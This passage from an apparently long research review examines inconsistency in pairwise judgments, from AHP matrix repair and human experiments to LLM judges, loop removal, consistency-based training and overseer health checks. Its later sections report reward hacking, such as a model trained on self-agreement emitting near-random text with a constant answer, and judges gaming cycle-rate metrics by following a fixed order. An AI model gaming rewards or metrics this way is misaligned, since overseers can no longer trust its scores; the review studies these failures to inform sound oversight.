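Even when the search identifies the right answer to change, it may not determine what the new value should be. Rácz (2022), in *Mixed-integer linear-fractional programming model and it's linear analogue for reducing inconsistency*, ran the same kind of search with a limit of 0.1 on the worst-triad index K. In one three-item matrix, the solver changed a ratio from 1/3 to 0.36, which just met the limit, although 0.4 would have made the matrix fully consistent. Of 137 real matrices, 105 needed no more changes for full consistency than for a K of 0.1. Others needed many more, sometimes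 over 30 percent of their entries.

### What averaging does to errors

Other algorithms adjust every answer a little. Benítez, Izquierdo and colleagues (2014), in *A simple formula to find the closest consistent matrix*, give a formula for the consistent matrix whose logarithms are closest to the judge's. For each pair of items, it averages the judge's direct answer with the ratios implied by going through each of the other items. The direct answer counts twice, so in logarithms the new value is

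(2 × direct answer + the sum of the n − 2 indirect ones)/n

The effect depends on where the errors came from. In these three-item cases, the ratios are A to B, B to C and A to C:

| Source of the inconsistency | True ratios | Judge's answers | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2, 2, 4 | 3, 2, 3 | 2.4, 1.6, 3.8 |
| A bias in one comparison | 1, 1, 1 | 8, 1, 1 | 4, 1/2, 2 |
| A loop with two wrong verdicts | 2, 2, 4 | 1/4, 1/4, 2 | 0.79, 0.79, 0.63 |

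For the judge with random errors, the largest error falls from a factor of 1.5 to about 1.26. One correct answer gets worse, but on average such losses are smaller than the gains. If errors are independent and equally large on average, the repair reduces their variance to 2/n of its original size, which is two thirds with three items and one fifth with ten.

The biased judge always overrates A against B and gets the other comparisons right. The repair lowers CR from 0.48 to zero and halves the bias, but it also makes both comparisons with C wrong by a factor of 2.

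The judge with the loop gets only one of its three verdicts right, that A beats C. That verdict is also the mildest, so the two wrong ones outweigh it in the repair. The repaired verdicts are perfectly consistent, but they rank C first, B second and A last, the reverse of the true order.

If the judge only names winners, there are no strengths to average, so someone has to choose a verdict to reverse. With an error rate of 20 percent, only about 40 percent of the verdicts inside loops are wrong, as the fifth section noted. Reversing a random verdict in an isolated loop therefore raises the average number of wrong verdicts from 1.2 to 1.4. The average rises for any judge that does better than guessing.

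For ratio judgments, replacing the original matrix with the closest consistent one often makes no difference to the final ranking. Benítez and colleagues prove that the consistent matrix's weights are the geometric means of the original matrix's rows. An analyst who already uses the geometric mean method therefore gets the same weights with or without the replacement.

### Evidence from simulations and experts

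Finan and Hurley (1997), in *The analytic hierarchy process*, simulated a decision-maker whose answers vary randomly around the true judgments. They took matrices with a CR already below 0.10 and made the smallest changes that would lower the CR by a given amount. On average, this made the results more reliable.

The simulation assumes unbiased answers, which favours adjustment. If the true judgments are consistent and the errors average out to zero, all of the inconsistency comes from error, so reducing it tends to bring the answers closer to the truth. The simulation leaves out judges with a steady bias and people whose real preferences are inconsistent. It supports adjusting answers when the inconsistency is random noise, but it can't show how much of people's inconsistency is random noise.

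A case with real experts also seems to favour adjustment. *Achieving Matrix Consistency in AHP through Linearization* (Benítez, Delgado-Galván and colleagues, 2011) describes work with a water company in Valencia, whose experts had compared seven criteria for choosing a policy on leaks. Adjusting their comparisons reduced CR from 0.11 to zero. The experts then accepted the researchers' new values for the three answers that had affected inconsistency most.

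It is unclear which numbers the experts approved, because the published matrix contained copying errors. For example, the experts had rated supply disruptions 5 times as important as water extraction. The 2011 paper printed the repaired ratio as 3.1, and the 2014 paper corrected it to 2.1. Approval also doesn't show that a new value is more accurate. The 2014 paper warns that the repaired matrix has "synthetic, forced, and artificial consistency" and that the judge may not recognise it as their own view. It recommends using the formula only to prompt discussion with the judge. Benítez, Carpitella and colleagues, in *Constrained consistency enforcement in AHP*, later added a way for the expert to limit the changes.

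### Experiments with people

Linares (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, found that automatically removing intransitivities from graduate students' comparisons did not make the resulting rankings represent their preferences better. Eighteen students compared five compact cars, both overall and on looks. An algorithm removed the inconsistencies and produced a new ranking, and most of the students said in a questionnaire that it was no better. A majority of 18 could be as few as ten students, and the experiment had no correct ranking to check against.

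Ishizaka and Antoniades, in *Are inconsistent decision better?*, added a task with known answers. Their 62 participants compared five ways of getting from Portsmouth to Gatwick airport and, separately, how close five cities are to Portsmouth. If a participant's CR was 0.1 or more, the software pointed out the most inconsistent answer and offered a chance to change it. A participant who declined saw the next most inconsistent answer, and so on, until CR fell below 0.1 or no answers were left. The software also automatically corrected the original answers. Participants then chose the ranking that best represented their view, without knowing how the software had produced each one.

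| | Original | Reconsidered | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of a city's weight | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.070 |
| Times closest to the true distances | 18 | 6 | 7 |
| Participants who preferred it, cities | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| Participants who preferred it, transport | 12 | 13 | 14 |

Automatic correction increased the average error by about half. Everyone who reconsidered their answers made them more consistent, but barely changed their accuracy. More participants preferred the reconsidered ranking of the cities than either of the other two, although it was least often the closest to the truth. People's satisfaction with a revised ranking is therefore weak evidence that the revision improved it.

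Automatic correction may have done poorly partly because Saaty's scale stops at 9, while the true weights of the nearest and farthest cities differ by a factor of 21. If the corrected ratios have to be consistent and stay on the scale, no two weights can differ by more than a factor of 9, though weights from inconsistent answers can. After automatic correction, the average weight of Southampton, the nearest city, fell from 0.42 to 0.34, further from its true weight of 0.47.

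The evidence against reconsidering is weaker. *Experimental evaluation of the effectiveness of an interactive inconsistency correction* (Antoniades and Ishizaka, 2014), an earlier report on 31 participants, found that the original ranking was closest to the true distances for 20 people, the reconsidered one for 9 and the automatic one for 2. But 13 of the 31 had made no corrections, so their original and reconsidered rankings were identical. If the count credited all 13 to the original ranking, that ranking was closest for only 7 of the 18 people who made corrections.

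*A note on consistency improvements of AHP paired comparison data* (Gaul and Gastes, 2012) also argues against relying on adjustment, calling it "not necessarily helpful" for computing acceptable weights. Brunelli's survey concludes that researchers disagree on the question, and they still do. Benítez and Serra-Jiménez (2025) call inconsistency "a major handicap" for Saaty's method, while *On estimation of priority vectors derived from inconsistent pairwise comparison matrices* (Kazibudzki, 2022) calls the supposed link between consistency and good estimates a "purely heuristic assumption".

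### Pressure to be consistent

A judge who agrees to reconsider may end up just trying to improve the consistency score. In consultations on marine and coastal management, some participants thought the analyst was pushing them towards a result chosen in advance, and some took offence at being called inconsistent. Others treated the score as a game and moved their answers towards "equal", which improves consistency but hides their preferences. Advice to users can encourage this. BPMSG's *Improving AHP consistency*, a guide for practitioners, suggests moving an answer up or down by 1 or 2 points, or accepting a CR of up to 20 percent.

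People also change their minds to agree with a formal method. *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries* (Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues) describes a 1990 experiment by Keeney and colleagues in which people ranked some options directly, evaluated them with a scoring method, and then gave a final ranking. In that final ranking, 80 percent changed their original order, mostly towards the method's result. They may have learned something from the method or deferred to it.

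Some tools are used while the judge is still answering. *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks* (Ishizaka and Siraj, 2020) describes one designed to catch contradictions that CR misses. In the paper's five-item example, the judge rates A at half of B and B equal to E, but A at 4 times E. The matrix passes with a CR of only 0.07, but the weights rank A above B, contrary to the judge's direct answer. Removing E from the matrix puts B ahead again.

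Their tool accepts any answer that earlier ones don't imply. With n items, there are n − 1 such answers. It compares every other answer with the ratios that earlier answers imply and suggests a correction if the gap is too large. For A and E, the implied ratio is 1/2, so the tool would flag an answer of 4. Ishizaka and Siraj used simulations to decide how large a gap to allow.

Checking consistency during entry can catch a slip while the judge still remembers the question. But the tool compares later answers with earlier ones, so a wrong early answer may lead it to flag a correct later one. Checking during entry also makes the final CR less informative, because the later answers are no longer an independent test of the earlier ones. An analyst using CR to assess the judge should calculate it from the answers the judge gave before any prompting.

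### Leaving inconsistent people out

In large anonymous surveys, analysts usually can't recontact respondents, so many analysts drop those whose CR exceeds a set limit. This can remove most of the sample. In online surveys, Tozer and Stokes found that only 25 percent of respondents met the usual limit of 0.1, and Hummel and colleagues found that only 26 percent met a much looser limit of 0.3. Sara and colleagues used a limit of 0.2, which 67 percent met.

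Dropping respondents who give inconsistent answers may leave a sample that doesn't represent the whole group. In a survey by Marre and colleagues, 72 percent of resource managers gave consistent answers, compared with 64 percent of the general public. Keeping only the consistent respondents would give managers slightly more influence in a pooled result.

Excluding people whose CR is above a threshold can also remove those with strong views and keep those who didn't think about the questions. Someone who answers "equal" every time has a CR of zero. Someone who strongly prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, and answers 9 each time, has a CR of 0.54 even though their order is clear. Danner and colleagues found that respondents who used extreme values to stress strong preferences were a main source of inconsistency in their study.

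A survey of 1,414 coastal residents in New South Wales shows how large this effect could be. The residents compared four types of coastal feature, and about 45 percent of them met the usual limit for the geometric consistency index. About 20 percent of all respondents answered "equal" every time, which is perfectly consistent, so they would make up more than two fifths of the sample if everyone who missed the limit were excluded. Some of them may have valued all four types equally, but others had probably clicked through without considering the questions.

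The researchers kept every respondent and changed inconsistent answers instead. Their algorithm repeatedly replaced the answer that differed most from what the respondent's other answers implied, and everyone met the consistency limit within eight rounds. But the ranking of the four types stayed the same for only about 58 percent of respondents. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not ask the rest which ranking they meant.

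## What happens when AI judgments are filtered, repaired or trained for consistency?

Methods designed to make AI judgments more consistent usually do so, but they tend to raise agreement with humans or with known answers much less. The clearest gains in accuracy come from methods that also add information, such as verdicts from more judges. Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself is the strongest intervention. It can raise accuracy quickly, but accuracy can then collapse if training continues.

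### Combining judges and removing loops

The mildest intervention leaves the judges alone and changes only how a developer combines their verdicts. Hu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, propose a method called PGED, which has three steps:

1. For every two responses, count the votes for each from all the judges.
2. Remove the smallest number of votes that leaves no loop.
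3. Rank each response by how many others it beats, either directly or through a chain of verdicts.

Suppose three judges all prefer A to B and B to C, but two of them prefer C to A. Dropping those two votes leaves the order A, B, C, and any other order would mean dropping at least four. Finding the fewest votes to drop takes too long in large tournaments, so PGED approximates it. It places responses with no remaining losses at the top and those with no remaining wins at the bottom. When there are no responses of either kind, it next places the one whose wins exceed its losses by the most.

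The test of the method used five benchmarks. Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question, and judges picked the best one. A program or an answer key can check the answers on four of the benchmarks, and the fifth, AlpacaEval, uses a win rate. The three small judges were Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B.

| How the answer was picked | HumanEval (code) | MATH | GSM8k (maths) | GAIA (assistant tasks) | AlpacaEval |
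|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B as judge | 61.0 | 74.7 | 86.5 | 12.1 | 31.0 |
| Same, loops removed | 68.9 | 75.3 | 87.5 | 12.3 | 31.2 |
| Same, Bradley-Terry scores | 62.8 | 75.0 | 86.6 | 12.1 | 32.9 |
| Three small judges combined | 69.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 12.7 | 31.0 |
| Same, loops removed | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.8 | 13.7 | 33.0 |

The small judges averaged 52.3 percent across the five benchmarks when each worked alone. Combining them raised this to 54.9 percent, and removing loops raised it to 57.0 percent. Most of these benchmarks have known answers, so the second gain is evidence that removing loops can improve accuracy.

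The comparison may overstate the benefit of loop removal, though. In a group of responses linked by loops, every response beats every other through some chain of verdicts. If the version without loop removal uses the same ranking step, it ties them all and breaks the tie by list order. Bradley-Terry scores don't have this problem. With Qwen2-72B as judge, removing loops beat Bradley-Terry by about ten problems out of 164 on HumanEval, but both averaged 51.6 percent on the other four benchmarks.

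Hu and colleagues also prove that their method recovers the true order with high probability, given enough judges. The proof assumes that a true order exists, that errors are independent, and that each judge gets each pair wrong less than half the time. For ten responses and an error rate of 30 percent, the formula requires about 375 judges to guarantee a 95 percent chance of recovering the order. Fewer may be enough in practice, but real judges share errors, as Kohli's panel did, which violates the independence assumption.

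The other two tests use less reliable measures of quality. When PGED ranked 30 models, removing loops raised the average correlation with AlpacaEval's own ranking from 70.7 to 72.5 percent, but that ranking also comes from a language-model judge. In the last test, PGED chose the best of eight responses as training data for a small model. Choosing the longest response instead, a rule that can never create a loop, achieved 60 percent of PGED's average gain in win rate over a random choice.

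### Dropping cyclic verdicts before training a judge

*ELSPR* filters machine-made verdicts intended for training a judge. It finds groups of responses linked by loops and removes the verdicts that create the loops, about a fifth of the data.

Training on the filtered data made the judge more consistent but only slightly more accurate. The share of responses in loop-linked groups, the measure from the second section, was 64.3 percent for a judge trained on all the data and 50.5 percent for one trained on the filtered data. Agreement with humans rose from 66.5 to 67.1 percent.

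A check by human raters shows which cases the filter removes:

| | Verdicts kept | Verdicts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among human raters | 52.6% | 34.4% |
| Agreement between the model's verdict and humans | 80.6% | 51.2% |

The removed verdicts are worse, but they also concern harder cases, where humans disagree more often and the two responses have more similar text. The remaining data therefore looks better partly because its questions are easier. If the raters saw representative samples, filtering raised the training data's agreement with humans from about 75 to 81 percent, but almost none of that gain carried over to the judge.

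Losing close cases matters when a judge will help train another model, because the responses it compares usually come from a single model and are often close in quality. The filter also does not remove biases that create no loops.

### Repairing the training data

A developer can also rewrite contradictory verdicts instead of dropping them. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured how consistent ten language models were and then tested a repair method. Its measure of transitivity is the share of randomly drawn groups of five items in which the verdicts contain no loop. Verdicts made by coin flip would score about 12 percent.

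Their first experiment shows how far consistency can change without a similar change in accuracy. The models judged three kinds of pairs, once directly and once after reasoning step by step. The table gives averages over the ten models:

| Task | Groups without a loop, direct | Groups without a loop, step by step | Agreement with humans, direct | Agreement with humans, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
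| Coherence of summaries | 90.8% | 64.1% | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| Relevance of documents | 87.2% | 72.4% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| Order of events | 92.8% | 69.6% | 68.4% | 62.2% |

When judging summaries, the models became far less consistent but agreed with humans as often as before. Both consistency and agreement with humans fell when they judged the order of events. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning may lead a model to apply different standards to different pairs.

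Across the ten models judging directly, the correlation between transitivity and agreement with humans was 0.53 for summaries, 0.57 for documents and −0.11 for events. The negative correlation for events is striking because ordering events is the most objective of the three tasks. Phi-3-mini had the highest transitivity on that task and the lowest agreement with humans.

The REPAIR method scores each item by subtracting its losses from its wins and dividing by its number of comparisons. It then ranks the items by score and produces new verdicts that fit the ranking and so contain no loops, including verdicts on pairs the judge never compared. But when comparisons are sparse, an item's score depends heavily on its opponents. An item that won its only comparison, against a weak opponent, outranks one that won three out of four against strong opponents.

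The researchers tested REPAIR on human comparisons of summaries. The comparisons had few loops, so the researchers added noise by reversing a random 10 percent of the verdicts. They then trained three copies of Llama-3-8B, one on the noisy data, one on the repaired data, and one on the repaired data with negated questions added. Repair more than doubled the number of verdicts, from 14,800 to 30,900.

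| Training data | Groups of five without a loop | Same winner after swapping the order | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 70.2% | 64.3% |
| Noisy | 91.9% | 88.4% | 70.3% |
| Repaired | 95.4% | 91.2% | 70.1% |
| Repaired, with negated questions | 95.2% | 90.5% | 69.7% |

Training on human verdicts, even noisy ones, produced most of the improvement. Repair then made the judge more consistent but did not change its agreement with humans. The test favoured repair because the errors were random reversals, which ranking tends to average out. If the human raters had shared a bias, the repaired ranking would have kept it.

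Liu and colleagues also argue that consistency helps when an algorithm relies on it. A sorting algorithm saves comparisons by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, it doesn't need to compare A with C. In their test of one such algorithm, Phi-3-mini produced a slightly better ranking than GPT-3.5-Turbo, although GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with humans slightly more often on single pairs. But Mistral-7B, the second most transitive of the five models tested, produced the worst ranking and agreed with humans least often. Agreement with humans predicted the quality of the rankings better than transitivity did.

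### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

The strongest intervention uses consistency as the reward in training. Most of the evidence comes from question answering, where consistency means giving the same answer each time and there are no preference loops to count.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a seven-billion-parameter model answer each maths problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that matched it. The training used no answer key.

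This training at first roughly doubled accuracy on new problems, and with two of the three training sets, peak accuracy matched that of a model trained on the true answers. On the hardest training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the highest possible reward because a constant answer always agrees with itself.

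In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with five rewards based on a model's confidence or the agreement among its own answers. Better settings only delayed the collapse, and even the most stable ones failed after about 1,000 steps. The type of failure depended on the reward. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer, which favours short answers, and the model's answers became too brief. Rewards that averaged certainty over the words led to repetitive text instead.

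They also explain why self-agreement can work at first. Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer. If training on one round of labels ran to completion, the new probability would be

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Each such round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40 percent rises to 64, 83 and then 93 percent. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but He and colleagues prove that it ends in the same place if the most common answer stays the same.

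The formula doesn't depend on whether the most common answer is correct. Training therefore makes the model right more often if that answer is usually right, but more confident in its mistake if it is wrong. When He and colleagues used a confidence reward to train a small model on each of 25 problems separately, its main answer changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became surer of the answer it already preferred.

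The effect on other problems is less predictable. In one experiment, the model trained on six problems where the most rewarded answers were mostly wrong, yet it learned to solve two unseen problems. Training can therefore be useful even when the most common answer to a training problem is wrong.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay collapse:

- Stop training when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding out 1 percent of the training problems was enough.
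- Calculate the labels once, from the original model, so that the model can't change its labels by changing its answers.
- Train only on the easiest third of the problems. The frequency of the most common answer can identify these without any known answers.

Only the first directly checks whether the model is still getting better. The second keeps any mistakes the original model made, and the third avoids the hard problems people might most want help with.

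### Using coherence to choose labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), coherence selects training labels without serving as a continuing reward. The method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels with a high score on

α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is high when a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. The weight α sets how much this counts in the score. ICM starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that best fits the rest, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, so it doesn't get stuck with poor early choices.

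For pairwise judgments, a contradiction means saying both that A is better than B and that B is better than A. ICM does not check for loops, so its results are not evidence that removing loops improves a judge. The table gives test accuracy for models trained on ICM's labels and on labels from people or answer keys:

| Task | Form | ICM labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions (GSM8K) | Is this answer correct? | 77.0% | 78.1%, correct labels |
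| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Is this answer correct? | 90.9% | 92.0%, correct labels |
| Gender of a blog's author | Which of two? | 79.7% | 80.5%, correct labels |
| Helpful and harmless responses (Alpaca) | Which of two? | 68.0% | 65.5%, one human's label per pair |

On Alpaca, where the reference verdicts were majority votes of four people, the method predicted the majority opinion better than training on single human opinions did. On the blog task, five people gave perfectly consistent labels but were only 60 percent accurate on the test pairs.

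Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labelled pairs, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another AI reward model produced these scores, so they are weaker evidence than the results from the tests with known answers.

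*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for results like these. Labels that fit together well under a pretrained model are simple relative to that model, and favouring simple explanations helps any learner avoid fitting noise. The benefit therefore depends on how well the pretrained model already captures the task.

Coherence doesn't help when the model has no suitable concept. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with mentioning the sun.

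Optimising for coherence can also pick out the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that work without correct labels, including a relative of ICM that needs less compute. When they added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen maths solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. When they asked whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

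Labels based on political leaning can be just as coherent as labels based on truth, so a coherence score can't detect a switch from one to the other. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed in the applications where these methods are most useful, because those applications have no correct labels to check against.

### Why an index loses information once it is a target

An ordinary judge's cycle rate is evidence of its accuracy because random noise causes both cycles and mistakes. Training a judge to produce fewer cycles breaks this link, because the judge can also reduce cycles by following any fixed order, right or wrong.

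If a judge gets a random 20 percent of pairs wrong, halving its errors would lower its expected cycle rate from 16 to 9 percent. If the judge instead chose by alphabetical order and departed from that order on 2 percent of pairs, the rate would fall to about 2 percent, but accuracy would fall to about 50 percent. A reward for fewer cycles would favour the alphabetical rule, which is probably also easier to learn.

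A judge may appear perfectly consistent without reading the responses. If the developer always shows the responses in the same list order and asks about each pair once, a judge that always picks the first response produces no cycles. If the developer asks about each pair in both orders and records a tie when the answers disagree, the same judge ties every pair, which also counts as perfectly consistent. Only randomizing the order separately for each pair would expose this judge, with a cycle rate of about 25 percent.

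Suppose half of a group of judges are good, and 80 percent of the good ones but only 20 percent of the bad ones have a cycle rate below 5 percent. A judge with a rate below 5 percent then has an 80 percent chance of being good. If training brings every judge below 5 percent, that chance falls to 50 percent, and a low rate no longer helps identify good judges.

Filtering and repair make the index a weaker measure of judge quality in a similar way, though less severely. A judge trained on data without loops should produce fewer loops whether or not the data are right, so we can infer little about accuracy from the lower loop rates after *ELSPR* and REPAIR.

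Wen and colleagues saw a shortcut of this kind in pairwise judging on Alpaca. Without the penalty for contradictions, ICM almost always gave every example the same label. Each label was then easy to predict from the others, even though A was labelled better than B and B better than A. Restoring the penalty ruled out that shortcut, but it would not rule out ranking responses alphabetically, because such a ranking contains no contradictions.

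## How should an overseer use these indices as a health check?

A cycle rate is most useful as one of several measurements an overseer takes regularly. It can show that something has changed and point to prompts that need a closer look. The overseer also needs reference verdicts to learn whether the judge is right.

### Collecting data that can contain loops

Many preference datasets cannot show a loop, because they hold one pair of responses per prompt. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 comparisons of this kind, each with one request for a website, two finished sites and one user's vote. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), two models answered each prompt. Extra responses don't help if nobody compares them with one another. The dataset in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) has about one accepted and 2.3 rejected responses per prompt, but each pair contains one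 accepted and one rejected response. Two rejected responses are never compared, so almost no set of three responses has all three comparisons.

The overseer therefore has to collect new verdicts:

1. Draw prompts at random from those the pipeline currently uses.
2. Collect k responses to each prompt from the same source as the pipeline, such as the model in training.
3. Ask the judge about every pair in both orders, each time in a fresh conversation. This takes k(k − 1) calls per prompt.
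4. Repeat the whole set twice more.
5. Keep these prompts and responses as a fixed set, and have the judge compare them again at every later audit.
6. Have the judge compare a separate set of pairs that have reference verdicts.

When the number of calls is limited, using more responses per prompt means testing fewer prompts. The table shows what an overseer gets from 1,500 calls if the judge gets a random 10 percent of pairs wrong. The last column assumes that true cycle rates also vary between prompts, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

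| Responses per prompt | Calls per prompt | Prompts | Triples | Standard error of r, prompts alike | Standard error of r, prompts vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 125 | 500 | 1.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 6 | 30 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 90 | about 17 | about 2,000 | 1.2 points | 2.3 points |

For a fixed number of comparisons, using ten responses per prompt instead of four gives four times as many triples. However, the index is hardly more precise even if all prompts are alike, and it is less precise if they vary. Four to six responses per prompt is a reasonable choice.

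The judge's calls cost between about $1 and $37 at the April 2026 prices that Norman and colleagues list, which range from $0.15 to $5.00 per million tokens. Fifty prompts with six responses each take 4,500 calls over three runs, and 200 reference pairs in both orders add 400. This estimate assumes 1,500 input tokens per call, or 7.35 million in total. A judge that writes out its reasoning costs more.

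Reference verdicts take far longer to collect if people have to supply them. The website dataset includes only votes from users who spent one to ten minutes on a pair. At that pace, 200 pairs would take about 3 to 33 hours.

### Swapped orders and repeated runs

Asking in both orders produces two verdicts per pair, which may disagree. Let p_AB be the share of calls in which A beat B. If the pipeline asks about each pair once, in a random order, the chance that it sees a loop among A, B and C is

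p_AB × p_BC × p_CA + p_BA × p_CB × p_AC

Suppose A beats B and B beats C in both orders, but the winner between A and C changes with the order. The formula gives 1 × 1 × ½ + 0 = ½, so the triple counts as half a loop. A pipeline that averages the two orders, or records a tie when they disagree, needs a loop count based on the verdicts it uses.

Order-swap disagreement is the share of pairs whose winner changes when the order of the responses is reversed. *LLMAdBench* (2026) also covers ties, which count as consistent only if they remain ties after the swap. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested with order swaps, median disagreement was 9 percent on MT-Bench and 17 percent on the harder JudgeBench.

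Noise alone can also change a verdict after a swap, so the overseer should compare the share of verdicts that change after a swap with the share that change when the order stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. But the order was random on every trial, so this average includes position effects as well as noise. The rate also varied widely across questions. About three in ten never produced a minority verdict, while 28 percent did so on more than a fifth of trials.

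Three runs are enough to measure instability. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that going from three runs to five did not significantly change the judges' measured agreement with themselves. Caching must be off, or the later runs may return stored answers. Settling each verdict takes more runs. Yagubyan needed an average of 11 before the majority verdict had a 95 percent chance of matching the majority of all 50.

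Stable verdicts are not necessarily accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small models score the same responses three times. Llama-3-8B repeated its score exactly for 97.3 percent of responses and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3 percent, but Llama agreed less with human ratings. On mathematics, its correlation with them was 0.03, compared with 0.51 for Qwen. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, similarly found that repeated essay marking makes a biased score more precise without removing the bias.

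### Choosing reference verdicts

A random sample of reference pairs can miss a bias, because the feature that the judge follows often goes together with quality. The overseer should therefore choose pairs on which each suspected shortcut would be right half the time. Useful cases include:

- a short correct answer against a long one with an error
- plain prose against a weaker answer with headings and bullet points
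- a hedged claim that fits the evidence against a confident one that doesn't
- another model's good answer against a weaker one by the judge's own model

An overseer can easily add a test for length bias to the health check, since padding answers with harmless text needs no expert. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used the same padding for every answer. Its measure of length bias was 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for a series of MiniMax judges. The newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed, so a more accurate judge needs these checks too.

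The pairs should also resemble the pipeline's own task. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, and Llama 3.3-70B ranked fifth. It ranked twentieth on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers.

### Why a low average affects many prompts

Gupta and Kumar ran the most detailed check of this kind, using eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. The table gives the mean cycle rate, then the share of articles with at least one cycle.

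| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8%, 33% | 1.2%, 37% | 3.3%, 67% | 1.1%, 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4%, 47% | 1.3%, 43% | 2.6%, 53% | 2.0%, 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2%, 50% | 2.5%, 57% | 2.4%, 60% | 2.3%, 50% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1%, 50% | 3.6%, 63% | 3.4%, 53% | 2.9%, 53% |

They conclude that the low averages hide widespread inconsistency. But eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a mean rate of 2.2 percent gives an average of 1.2 loops per document. The next table compares the observed shares for coherence with two simple models. In one, each triple has the same chance of forming a loop, independently of the others. In the other, the judge has the same error rate on every pair, so a single mistake can create several loops in one document.

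| Judge | Loops per document | Affected documents, independent loops | Affected documents, equal error rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.4 | 36% | 16% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.8 | 55% | 26% | 47% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 1.2 | 71% | 38% | 50% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 2.3 | 90% | 60% | 50% |

For three of the judges, the observed share falls between the two models' predictions, so it is about what the low average implies. The share also rises with the number of responses. With all 16 summaries in the original dataset, each document would have 560 triples, and Llama's rate of 0.8 percent would mean an average of four or five loops per document. An overseer should not treat finding at least one loop in half the prompts as a warning sign on its own.

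Mistral's loops, however, are more concentrated than either model predicts. Its worst document contains 17 loops, about a quarter of Mistral's total for coherence. Documents like this are worth reading by hand.

Gupta and Kumar also compared each judge's overall ranking of the eight summarisation systems with the human ranking for coherence. Mistral's ranking matched the human one on only 15 of the 28 pairs of systems, barely better than chance, although the accuracy formula from the fourth section would put its accuracy at 96 percent. Llama had the fewest loops but came third with 22 pairs, behind GPT-4o-mini with 24 and Qwen with 23. Reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove the loops raised Llama's score by one pair, lowered GPT-4o-mini's by one and left the other two unchanged.

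The loop counts may be too low. With three calls per pair, the judges can't have seen both orders equally often, so a preference for the summary shown first may have hidden some loops.

### Prediction sets as another signal

Gupta and Kumar's other check applies to scores instead of comparisons, and it needs human scores. Each judge rated summaries from 1 to 5. On half of the data, Gupta and Kumar found a distance large enough to cover the gap between the judge's score and the human score in at least 90 percent of cases. For each summary in the other half, the prediction set contains every score within that distance of the judge's score. If the distance is 1 and the judge gives a 3, the set is 2, 3 and 4.

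The width of the set has been proposed as a sign of how far to trust each score. Over all judges and criteria, its correlation with the judge's error was 0.58. Within a single criterion, however, the correlation ranged from −0.01 to 0.34, so much of the overall correlation comes from differences between criteria.

The width also gives no information about a summary beyond the score the judge gave it. For one judge and criterion, the distance is the same for every summary, and the set is narrower only where the scale cuts it off. With a distance of 1, a score of 5 gives a set of two and a score of 3 gives a set of three. At that distance, following Gupta and Kumar's advice to accept sets of one or two scores means trusting only scores of 1 and 5.

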